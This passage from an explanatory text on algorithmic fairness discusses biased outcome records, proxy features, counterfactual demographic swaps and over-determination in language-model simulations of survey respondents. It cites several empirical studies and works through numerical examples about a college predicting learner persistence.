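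Removing age helps much less if other features predict it. If they explain 80 percent of its variance, the squared bias falls only from 0.0113 to 0.0101. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels caused the most unfairness in datasets whose other features were strong proxies for the group. Even with fairly weak label bias, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether could serve its members better than including them with biased labels.

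### When an extra feature does harm

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when a model trained on a biased record should leave a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the feature in question and X all the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

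Leaving Z out helps when, among people with the same other features, a higher Z goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. It also helps when Z is related to the recorded outcome but not to the true one, as age is in world B.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a feature with a constant weight, the general equation behind it reduces to

error with Z − error without Z = c(c − 2w) × V.

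Both errors are measured against the truth. Here c is the weight that best predicts the record, w is the weight that would best predict the truth, and V is the variance in Z that the other features can't predict. In world B, c is 0.15, w is 0 and V is 0.25, so adding age raises the error by 0.0056, as in the table. As with the exaggerated weights discussed earlier, a feature whose true weight is positive raises the error once c is more than twice w. The college should therefore drop age if more than half of its weight comes from the tutors' bias, but the model is more accurate with age if less than half does.

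A feature can be related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the actual behaviour in the other. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods have little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. That person is therefore less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again.

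Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this case in a 2023 preprint, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their equations imply that, when neighbourhood and behaviour are unrelated, adding the neighbourhood cuts the typical error in predicting arrests from 0.97 to 0.91 but raises the typical error in predicting behaviour from 0.99 to 1.07. That is worse than the error of 1 from guessing the average for everyone. With these settings, the signs are opposite only while the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09, but adding the neighbourhood worsens predictions of behaviour until the correlation reaches about 0.38.

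They then used real records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about its link with location. The model without location was better at identifying future offenders when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the model with location was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. So the right choice of model depends on how location relates to offending, which can't be determined from the arrest data.

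The medical example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues includes a measure of the true outcome. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had earlier examined a commercial tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their spending. Black patients were less likely to be chosen than equally sick White patients, because unequal access to care had kept their spending down. Using a synthetic version of those records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future spending. One used 150 predictors, and the other used the 128 that remained after removing demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

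This result is good evidence that extra features can do harm in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the demographic inputs. Past spending was among the 22 predictors removed, and it may have caused most of the harm. The count of chronic diseases may also be biased, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases.

### Which way is the record biased?

There is good reason to think that arrest records overstate drug offending by Black people, though the same may not be true of every crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

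The pattern is different for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Most of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. When the researchers adjusted for details of the crime, the size and even the direction of the estimated effect of race depended on which crimes they included.

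A developer therefore can't apply one racial correction to all arrest data. The analysis also covers only crimes that the police knew about, so it doesn't measure differences in which crimes people report.

### Past decisions can distort the record

Wrong ratings and missed crimes are examples of what Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error. It is one of five sources of *target-variable bias*, their term for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in the data. The other four arise when earlier decisions affected the outcome or determined whether anyone recorded it.

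| Source | What goes wrong | How it could involve age at the college |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the true outcome | Tutors overrate older learners |
| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | Older learners got more tutoring |
| Selective labels | The data show outcomes for only some people | Rejected applicants have no results |
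| Selection bias | Personal characteristics influenced the earlier decision | Staff set a lower bar for older applicants |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Staff judged planning skill in unrecorded interviews |

A demographic input can gain predictive weight from either of the first two sources alone. Suppose 60 percent of learners of any age finish without tutoring and 80 percent finish with it. If half of the older learners and none of the younger ones were tutored, 70 percent of older learners finish, against 60 percent of younger ones. A model without data on tutoring will give age a weight of 10 percentage points. If the college then uses the model to decide who needs tutoring, it will pass over older learners, whose higher completion rate was due only to tutoring.

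The other three sources are most dangerous when combined. Suppose half of the applicants in each age group plan well, and 80 percent of good planners would finish the course, compared with 50 percent of poor planners. Staff admit every older applicant, but admit younger applicants only if they show good planning at interview. Of those admitted, 65 percent of the older learners finish, compared with 80 percent of the younger learners. The model will therefore rate older applicants as 15 percentage points less likely to finish, although applicants of both ages are equally likely to do so. If the data included the interview results, the college could compare good planners of both ages, and the effect of age would disappear.

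When no decision affects the outcome, only measurement error remains. Guerdan and colleagues put labels from human annotators in this category, and survey answers used as outcomes will usually belong there too. Researchers often ignore even measurement error. In 66 of the 72 experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, researchers treated the recorded outcome as the true one.

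### Using a second outcome

The college can look for bias in the tutors' ratings by finding another record of persistence with different errors. Its software might log how long each learner keeps working on a very hard exercise. If both records are on the same scale,

weight on age in a record = right weight + that record's bias towards older learners.

Suppose age gets a weight of 0.15 when the model predicts tutors' ratings and 0 when it predicts logged persistence. If the log is fair, the tutors' bias accounts for all 0.15. If the weights are 0.15 and 0.05, the ratings favour older learners by 0.10 more than the log does. The comparison gives only the difference between the two biases, so it won't detect the bias if both records overrate older learners equally.

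The test doesn't need a huge sample. If each record has a reliability of 0.8, about 350 learners of each age would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15. It is harder to be sure that both records measure the same construct. Older learners might work longer on the exercise because they have quieter homes, and then the log would differ from the ratings for a reason unrelated to the tutors.

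Guerdan and colleagues recommend a broader version, *outcome cross-validation*, in which developers train a model on one outcome and test it on several others. The medical tool shows why this is useful. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) reports that the tool's predictions showed no racial bias when judged by healthcare costs but a strong bias when judged by other measures of health, such as chronic conditions. It also warns that switching to a fairer measure doesn't guarantee fairness on the others.

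### Hiding age from the raters

The college could instead ask new tutors to rate the same work with names, photographs and dates of birth removed. The gap between older and younger learners would disappear in world B but remain in world A, where older learners really are more persistent and their work would show it.

Blinding removes the raters' bias only if they can't guess who is older. If they guess correctly 75 percent of the time and add 0.15 for anyone they think is older, older learners gain 0.1125 on average and younger learners gain 0.0375, which leaves a gap of 0.075, half the original bias. Blinding also can't remove bias from before the rating, such as when the first tutors gave older learners more help with the work.

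A fall in older learners' ratings after blinding doesn't always mean the first tutors were wrong. A tutor who has seen little of a learner's work, and who knows that older learners are more persistent on average, could reasonably use age as Kelley's formula does. The college should therefore check whether a gap remains in the blinded ratings, as well as how much it shrank.

A language model could do the rating more cheaply, but its mistakes may not be random either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined labels a language model had assigned to LinkedIn data. The labels were an input to a regression rather than its outcome, but the same problem can arise with outcomes. The people the model missed tended to be better paid, and those misses accounted for all of the bias in the estimated effect on pay. More data would not have reduced this bias, though it would have made the wrong estimate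 look more precise.

### Combining several imperfect outcomes

If the college has several records of persistence, it can treat true persistence as a latent trait that influences all of them. The main difficulty is deciding how much of a gap between groups is real.

Suppose the tutors rate five aspects of persistence. They rate four fairly but overrate older learners by 0.75 on the fifth, "responds maturely to setbacks". The average rating is then 0.15 too high for older learners, as in world B. With a single measurement model for everyone, most of this gap would appear as a real difference in persistence. Fitting a separate model for each age group, with each group's average set to zero, would remove the gap, but it would also remove any real difference in average persistence between the groups.

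*Alignment optimisation* is a compromise that starts with the separate models and then looks for the group averages and spreads that make the questions work as similarly as possible in both groups. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) explains that the method penalises differences between the groups in the questions' loadings and thresholds (a threshold serves as the intercept for questions with fixed answer options). The usual penalty is roughly the square root of each difference, so it favours one large difference over many small ones.

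If the college assumes no real gap in persistence, only the fifth aspect differs between the groups, and the penalty is √0.75 = 0.87. If it assumes a real gap of 0.15, the four fair aspects seem to underrate older learners by 0.15 each, the fifth still overrates them by 0.60, and the penalty is 4 × √0.15 + √0.60 = 2.32. The first assumption has the lower penalty, so alignment gives the correct explanation. But if the tutors had overrated older learners by 0.15 on all five aspects, assuming a real gap of 0.15 would reduce the penalty to zero, and alignment would wrongly count the bias as persistence.

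*Predicting psychological constructs from biased measurements* used simulations to test whether alignment helps machine learning models in psychology. The researchers trained models to predict scores from questionnaires that lacked measurement invariance. When the scores came from a single measurement model that did not account for this, the trained models reproduced the bias, so people with the same true level could get different predictions because of their group. Aligned scores could improve the predictions, but only under certain conditions. The example of the five ratings suggests that one condition is that most of the questions are fair.

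*Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) compared the other two approaches. In simulated health data, a single model for both racial groups gave smaller prediction errors within groups and better calibrated risk scores than separate models did. Real health data also supported the single model. However, the simulation included a real group difference that affected health, and separate models erased it. In world B there is no real difference to preserve, so the only group difference a single model would keep is the tutors' bias.

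All of these methods are less reliable when the records share the same errors. Five ratings by one tutor may all reflect that tutor's general opinion of a learner, and a measurement model can easily end up measuring that opinion instead of the trait. Scores computed from a measurement model can also lack invariance even when every question has it, as Lai and Tse (2024) show in *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?*

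### Putting a limit on the error

When there is no second outcome and no way to rate people again, the college can state its assumptions about the error and work out what they imply. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to write such assumptions into a model as rules. In its loan example, the recorded label is biased against one group and also contains random mistakes. This approach works well if the rules are right, but the developer has to know how the errors arise.

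The college needs less knowledge if it assumes only a maximum size for the error. If it is confident that tutors overrate older learners by no more than 0.05, at least 0.10 of the 0.15 weight is right for predicting true persistence, so age should stay in the model, ideally with a smaller weight. If the tutors' bias could be anywhere between 0 and 0.15, the college can't tell whether including age helps or harms.

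Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova applied this idea to COMPAS, a tool for scoring criminal defendants. COMPAS had rated 23 percent of White defendants with no new arrest as high risk, and 48 percent of those with a new arrest as low risk. It rated Black defendants with no new arrest as high risk more often, and those with a new arrest as low risk less often. Journalists at ProPublica took these gaps as evidence of bias. Critics replied that such gaps are expected when one group has more new arrests.

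Suppose some White defendants reoffended without being caught, while the records for Black defendants are complete. If the true gap in the first rate is smaller than the recorded one, COMPAS must have rated fewer than 23 percent of these hidden reoffenders as high risk. If the true gap in the second rate is smaller, COMPAS must have rated more than 52 percent of them as high risk. These can't both be true, so at least one gap is wider than the records show, however many hidden reoffenders there are.

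To test the critics' explanation, the researchers assumed that enough White reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. This required 12 percent of White defendants to be hidden reoffenders. If the critics were right, the gaps in error rates should have disappeared, but they grew under most assumptions about how COMPAS had rated the hidden reoffenders.

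## Does the model react to a demographic cue that carries no information?

The tests so far rely on records of real people, but anyone who can run a model can also experiment on it directly. In a *counterfactual swap*, an analyst changes only the *cue*, the specific way the input signals group membership, and records whether the prediction changes. For example, the college could enter the same questionnaire answers twice, once with the label "younger" and once with "older".

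The prediction would rise by 0.15 in all four worlds, because that is the weight on age in each. The college would learn that the model uses the cue, which is useful with a language model because it has no simple formula to inspect. But the swap can't show whether that weight is justified. An analyst who treated every change as a stereotype would wrongly fault the model in world A, where older learners really are more persistent.

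When the prediction is a category, researchers usually report the *flip rate*, the share of predictions that change. It is an awkward measure because it depends on how many people are near the cutoff as well as on how strongly the model reacts. Suppose the college classes learners as persistent if their prediction is above 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve and the age label has a weight of 0.15, relabelling the younger learners as older would change the result for about 6 percent of them. With a cutoff of 2.0, it would change the result for only about 0.5 percent.

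Many language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time will give two different answers to 18 percent of pairs of identical prompts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The analyst therefore needs to run the same prompt twice to get a baseline for how often answers change by chance. Counting the changes in each direction also helps, because ten changes to yes and ten to no leave the average prediction unchanged.

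### Claims on which the groups agree

A swap is more informative on cases where the cue can't help. The condition is

P(outcome | other inputs, group) = P(outcome | other inputs).

Suppose 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women believe a rumour. Knowing a person's gender then doesn't help predict whether they believe it. If swapping the gender changes the model's prediction, at least one of the two predictions is worse than it could be.

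Even this doesn't prove that the model has learned a false stereotype. Women might believe slightly fewer rumours overall, and the model might apply that true average to every rumour, including those on which men and women agree. That would be overgeneralising, but it could improve the model's predictions on other rumours. The analyst should therefore compare flip rates on balanced and ordinary cases. If the model can distinguish cases where the cue matters from those where it doesn't, its predictions will flip less often on the balanced ones.

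Researchers also need many judgements per case to check that the groups are really balanced. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other believe a claim, and researchers ask five people from each. The two groups will give equal numbers of yes answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent if half of each group believed the claim. A match is therefore very weak evidence that the groups agree. With 50 people from each group, the chances of a match fall to about 1 percent and 8 percent, respectively.

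Balanced ratings don't help either if the record is biased. In world B, older and younger learners with equal ratings still differ by 0.15 in true persistence.

### Three tests on misinformation

Borah and colleagues used balanced claims in BeliefSim, their study of how well language models predict which claims people believe. In one of their two American datasets, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events and disasters. In the other, 409 people each judged the same 100 claims. The demographic cues were gender, age (35 or under against 60 or over), education (whether the person had completed high school) and, in the smaller dataset only, whether the person lived in a rural or urban area. Each prompt contained at most one of these cues.

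In the first test, *utility*, the researchers checked whether a demographic cue improved predictions when the prompt said nothing else about the person, and then swapped the cue. To test *shortcut reliance*, they swapped the cue on claims that both groups had judged similarly. To test *complementarity*, they deleted 70 percent of the statements about a person's beliefs from the prompt and compared predictions with and without the cue.

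| Model | Flip rate, ordinary claims | Flip rate, balanced claims | Flip rate, cue added to partial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 12.8% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.2% | 15.5% | 5.8% |

(Each figure is the average over the four cues. All seven models are small by current standards.)

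If a model reacted to the cues only where they were informative, its flip rate would fall sharply on the balanced claims. Only one of the seven rates fell at all, from 10.3 to 8.2 percent. When the person's education changed, Llama-3-8B changed 32 percent of its predictions on ordinary claims and 33 percent on balanced ones. This comparison is better evidence of misuse than either figure alone. But the balanced sets were small. The 33 percent is 12 of 36 cases, so even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be from about 20 to 50 percent.

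A model with a low flip rate can still simulate people poorly. Mistral-7B had the lowest rate on ordinary claims but predicted only 70 percent of judgements correctly in the larger dataset, compared with 96 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. A model's written explanations also do not reliably show what changed its answer. As evidence of stereotyped reasoning, Borah and colleagues quote outputs that use the person's education to justify a prediction. But Mistral-7B mentioned education in all 36 of its outputs on the balanced education set, and its flip rate on that set was zero.

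Demographics alone made predictions slightly worse, on average, than no information about the person. Adding them to statements about beliefs raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. When most of the belief statements were missing, every demographic cue helped Qwen and most helped Mistral, but the effects were mixed or harmful in most of the other models. Borah and colleagues conclude that demographics are a weak prior at best.

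They then trained three of the models in two stages. In the first, a small added component learned to predict how each demographic group had answered 126 questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In the second, they froze that component and trained another to predict a participant's judgement from its output and the claim. Flip rates fell to between 0 and 0.8 percent, even for Llama-3-8B. On participants from a second study, the best of these models was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent after ordinary one-stage training.

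This is less reassuring than it looks, because the average change in predicted probability was still between 0.7 and 4.3 percentage points, though that was rarely enough to change a yes-or-no prediction. In the second study, participants also judged claims from the same pool as the training claims, so a model that had learned the usual verdict on each claim and ignored the person would do well there, and its predictions would never flip.

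Borah and colleagues warn that flips don't always mean stereotyping, and that a model with few flips may still carry demographic effects through beliefs or other features correlated with the group.

### Group averages in the form of beliefs

That second warning applies to BeliefSim's most successful prompts. These raised average accuracy from 56.8 to 65.6 percent in the smaller dataset and from 88.9 to 90.9 percent in the larger one, and Borah and colleagues infer that beliefs may predict more than demographics. But the prompts used what they call *imputed beliefs*, each of which was the most common answer to a survey question among people of the participant's gender, age group, education or living area, rather than the participant's own belief.

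So if two women judged a claim differently, the prompt based on their gender would describe them both with the same beliefs. An imputed belief B depends only on the group G, which means that

P(outcome | G, B) = P(outcome | G).

A perfect predictor that already knew the group would gain nothing from B. The models' predictions did improve, probably because the statements included information about what members of the group tend to think, which the models had not inferred from the label. The result shows that demographic information can work better in one form than in another, but not that a trait of the individual works better than the group label.

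The same equation changes how the other results should be interpreted. If a group's imputed beliefs are enough to identify the group, the label adds no information to them, so the gain of 0.2 to 1.2 points can only reflect how the models handled the prompt. The complementarity test removed statements about the group but no evidence about the person. If an analyst swaps the label but keeps the imputed beliefs, a model that relies entirely on group averages may not flip its prediction.

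BeliefSim did include some individual evidence, the participant's judgements of two other claims. These *observed beliefs* predicted less well than the imputed ones, but the comparison was uneven. Two true-or-false judgements are a very noisy measure of anybody's beliefs, and the researchers divided the imputed beliefs into seven kinds, such as trust in experts or moral values, and reported the most accurate kind. A fair test would give the model each participant's own answers to the survey questions, then check what the label adds.

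### When the right answer is fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid the sampling problem by using questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the group. Wang and Song (2026) did this for hate speech in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck gives all seven versions of a template the same label, hateful or not. The cue here describes the target of a sentence rather than a person whose behaviour the model predicts, but the test is the same.

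Four language models classified the sentences. Each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set (the average of its accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts). Yet changing the group changed the verdict on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for one model, and on 6.2, 2.2 and 0.9 percent for the others. To see who was affected, Wang and Song calculated

excess error = error rate for one group − average error rate for the other six on the same templates.

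The two models with the most flips missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Unlike a flip rate, this measure shows which group the errors affect. It can also show that a model is less biased than its overall error rates suggest. One model wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6 percent for any other group, but on identical templates the gap was only 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

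The models' explanations suggest why they made these errors. One model described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. It made this distinction in 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed the version about women. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly reduce the gap.

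Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because changing one word can change what the rest of the sentence implies. A speaker who threatens "that woman" may be referring to her in the most ordinary way, while a speaker who threatens "that trans person" has chosen to mention group membership. That doesn't explain why one model also missed "Women are just so sickening".

### Labels, names and dialects

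The analyst also has to choose a cue. A prompt can state that a person is Black, give a name common among Black Americans, or include text in African American Vernacular English. Researchers often use only one of these and treat the result as the model's reaction to race.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. Three language models gave advice about seeing a doctor, asking for a salary or the legality of some treatment. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's group with a stated label, a first name, earlier conversations or, for race only, dialect.

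One study measured how far a cue moved the model's answer to each prompt from the answer it gave without any cue. These shifts had an average correlation of 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group, and a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of cue. The form of the cue therefore affected the answers more than the group it signalled did. Much of the shift may come from adding text to the prompt, so a Black-sounding name should be compared with a White-sounding one, not with a blank.

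The choice of cue could also reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue indicated better outcomes for Black users and another indicated worse ones, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An analyst using a single cue would have contradicted the result from the majority of cues about 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

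One reason is that the models did not always link the cue to the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the three models to infer the user's race, two identified it from a stated label 99 percent of the time, but from dialect only 10 to 15 percent of the time and from earlier conversations less than 2 percent. Another reason is that cues change the wording of a prompt. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in any other model's, so it was apparently reacting to the language itself.

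Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models and found that results for different cues were highly correlated. They correlated the answers themselves, whereas the figure of 0.66 from Tonneau and colleagues is a correlation between changes from a baseline, so the two results need not conflict. Answers to easy and hard questions differ under any cue, which raises the correlation between answers. Both studies found that the choice of cue can change conclusions about group differences. In Weeber and colleagues' study, more explicit cues produced larger differences. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests this may be because training texts link explicit labels more directly to claims about groups.

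The contrast between names and dialect is especially large in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which covers 19 models and about four million judgements. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the name. In another, they judged texts with the same content in standard and African American English.

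| Judgement | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Would be hireable | +3 points (higher in all 19 models) | −31 points (lower in all 19) |
| Is self-disciplined | −6 points (lower in 18) | −15 points (lower in 16) |

(Changes in the share of yes answers, averaged over the models.)

Dialect also reduced the share of texts that the models labelled professional by 77 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in every model. In the names experiment, which also covered Arab, Asian and Hispanic names, only 116 of the 2,964 tests were significant. Someone auditing hiring with names alone would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest to check.

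The dialect results are harder to interpret because a dialect swap rewrites the whole text. Whether a text sounds professional depends partly on writing conventions, so a model might lower that rating without concluding anything about the writer. This explanation is much weaker for ratings of self-discipline. The experiment shows that dialect changed the judgements. But the texts came with no record of how disciplined or employable anybody was, so the case for calling the change an error depends on the texts having the same content.

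### What else does a name signal?

In any such swap, a cue for race may also signal class, region or age. If a model gives a lower prediction for a Black-sounding name, it may be reacting to the income it associates with that name rather than to race.

Language models can differ widely in what they infer from the same name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave four models 30 names, one at a time and without context, and asked what each name suggested. All four identified the intended race every time, but one rated 93 percent of the Black-sounding names as lower in social status, while another rated none that way. The same list of names could therefore test for race in one model and for a mixture of race and class in the other. These ratings may not carry over to longer prompts. When Tonneau and colleagues put names into requests for advice and allowed "unknown" as an answer, the two models that recognised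 race from names at all did so in only 5 to 36 percent of cases.

An analyst can check what the model associates with each name and choose names that match on class, or vary class separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an audit of how language models treat users in Chile, used first names and surnames to create all four combinations of gender and high or low status. With this design, an analyst can calculate the difference between men and women within each status level. If that difference disappears, the one found in the original swap probably reflected status.

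### Can anyone change only race?

A deeper objection is that "changing only race" may not make sense, however carefully the analyst chooses the names. The debate began with experiments on people. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that when they sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Many social scientists consider such experiments the best test for discrimination because they appear to isolate the effect of race.

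Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that there is no such isolated effect. Most scholars say they regard race as a social category created by slavery, segregation and law, rather than a physical mark like freckles. If so, changing the racial cue also changes what other facts about the person mean. An employer may know that segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, and so read the same high school diploma differently on two résumés. The candidates therefore differ in more than race, even though their credentials match on paper. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts these experiments as evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade us because we already think that people with those credentials deserve equal treatment.

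Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the experimenter changes a signal of race, not race itself. Similarly, a researcher cannot turn a forged painting into an original, but can test whether authenticity affects prices by telling buyers that an original is a forgery and seeing how their offers change. This works as long as such signals are usually reliable outside the experiment. The method works for names and race on the same condition, even if race is a social category.

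*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers another reply, which is that race can be a cause even though it changes only when some of the things that make it up change. Similarly, if a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it pecks at an object because the object is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. Researchers then have to state which things make up race.

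*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) narrows the dispute to that last step. If perceiving someone's race includes forming beliefs about their income, a researcher who holds income fixed removes part of the effect they set out to measure. The paper argues that researchers should defend their assumptions about what race includes and what treatment would be fair, but it does not reject experiments on discrimination. The same choice arises in the Chilean design, because someone who regards class as part of what race or gender means in a society would want to see the difference both before and after adjusting for status.

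When the subject is a model, the swap is clear because the analyst enters one text and then another, but the result is harder to describe. Kohler-Hausmann's diploma has a close counterpart in world A, where the same questionnaire score indicates more persistence in an older learner than in a younger one, so a model that treats the two differently is more accurate. The safer description is therefore that changing the cue changed the prediction, not that the model reacted to race or age alone. The analyst should then check whether real outcomes justify the change.

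### Crossing the cue with the trait

A single swap can't show what the model inferred from the cue. A *factorial design*, which tests every combination of two or more inputs, gives a better idea. Mossé and colleagues recount that Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of their résumés, and that a better résumé raised callbacks more for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Swapping names on résumés of only one quality would not have revealed this difference.

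The college could do the same with age and planning skill. It would ask a language model to predict exam marks for different versions of the same invented learner. Each version would be labelled older or younger, and described as a good planner, as a poor planner or without any mention of planning. Three models might respond as follows.

| | Planning not mentioned | Poor planner | Good planner |
|---|---|---|---|
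| Model 1 | +1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Model 3 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 0 |

(Each figure is the change in the predicted mark when the label changes from younger to older.)

An ordinary swap would show the same 1.6-mark difference in all three models. The full design shows that Model 1 uses age as a proxy for planning and stops using it once planning information is given. Model 2 adds marks for age regardless of the planning information it is given. Model 3 raises its predictions for older learners with poor planning but not for younger ones, so planning affects its predictions less for older learners.

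In real records, good planners may also have quieter homes, but here the college writes the descriptions and can keep the rest of the text the same. The model may still infer a quiet home from the words "good planner". If the college suspects this, it should also vary other relevant facts.

Model 2 isn't necessarily biased. "Good planner" is as imprecise as a noisy planning test, so a small effect of age may be accurate if older learners plan better on average. The college can reduce this imprecision by giving the model an exact planning score and the test's reliability. To find out whether the remaining 1.6 marks are right, it would have to compare the exam results of real older and younger learners with the same score.

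## Does the model assume group differences of the right size?

A model can use a cue in the right direction but give it too much weight. In world A, a weight of 0.15 on age makes the predicted gap between older and younger learners match the real gap of 0.50. A weight of 0.28 would widen the predicted gap to 0.63, about a quarter too wide, but the model would still pass the accuracy test described earlier. To catch this error, the college has to compare the predicted gap with the gap among real people.

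*Over-determination* means treating group membership as more predictive of behaviour than it is among real people. It is a particular worry with language models, because usually nobody has fitted them to the people they simulate. The balanced claims in the BeliefSim study were a special case of comparing the model's gap between groups with the real one, which was about zero for those claims.

### Four language models and a lookup table

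Chen and colleagues looked for over-determination in ten questions about American attitudes from the General Social Survey and 16 questions about values in 63 countries from the World Values Survey. They sampled about 100 people per question and gave each person's demographics to a language model. The American profiles included race, education, political views and party, and the international ones included country, age and education. They asked the model for the person's answer in one prompt and for the probability of every possible answer in another. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are no longer the newest models.

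Chen and colleagues built a *demographic lookup* as a standard for judging accuracy. For each American, it returns the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it matches on education and race alone, and if that group is also too small, it uses everyone. They built the lookup from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

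The lookup was right 58.9 percent of the time on the American questions, and no language model beat it. Sonnet tied with it when prompted for probabilities, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 49.6 percent when prompted for a single answer. A logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2 percent. On the international questions, the lookup was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the language models were 11 to 22 points worse. However, the lookup is a table of past answers, so nobody can build one for a question that no survey has included, which is when a simulation would be most useful.

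### How much of the variation does the group explain?

To measure over-determination, Chen and colleagues used a statistic called η² (eta-squared):

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation.

It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. Their index is

η²(model) − η²(human),

which is positive if group membership explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's.

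The index was positive for nearly every combination of question and group. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for real people and up to 67 percent for the models. Larger models were no better, and Sonnet's median index was higher than Haiku's on both surveys.

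The researchers also compared gaps between groups directly, using the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. In Sonnet's single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Across all the models, typical gaps were roughly two to four times their real size. Real education groups differed by under 5 points on whether government or individuals should provide for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74. A company using Sonnet's answers to find the group most inclined towards a view would have picked the wrong group half the time in the American data.

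### Two ways to get the same η²

A high η² doesn't show that a model has exaggerated the gap between groups. If two groups are equally large and equally varied,

η² = gap² ÷ (gap² + 4 × SD²),

where SD is the standard deviation within each group. A model can therefore raise η² by widening the gap or by making the members of each group too alike. Suppose older and younger people answer a question on a ten-point scale.

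| Answers | Gap between groups | SD within groups | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6% |
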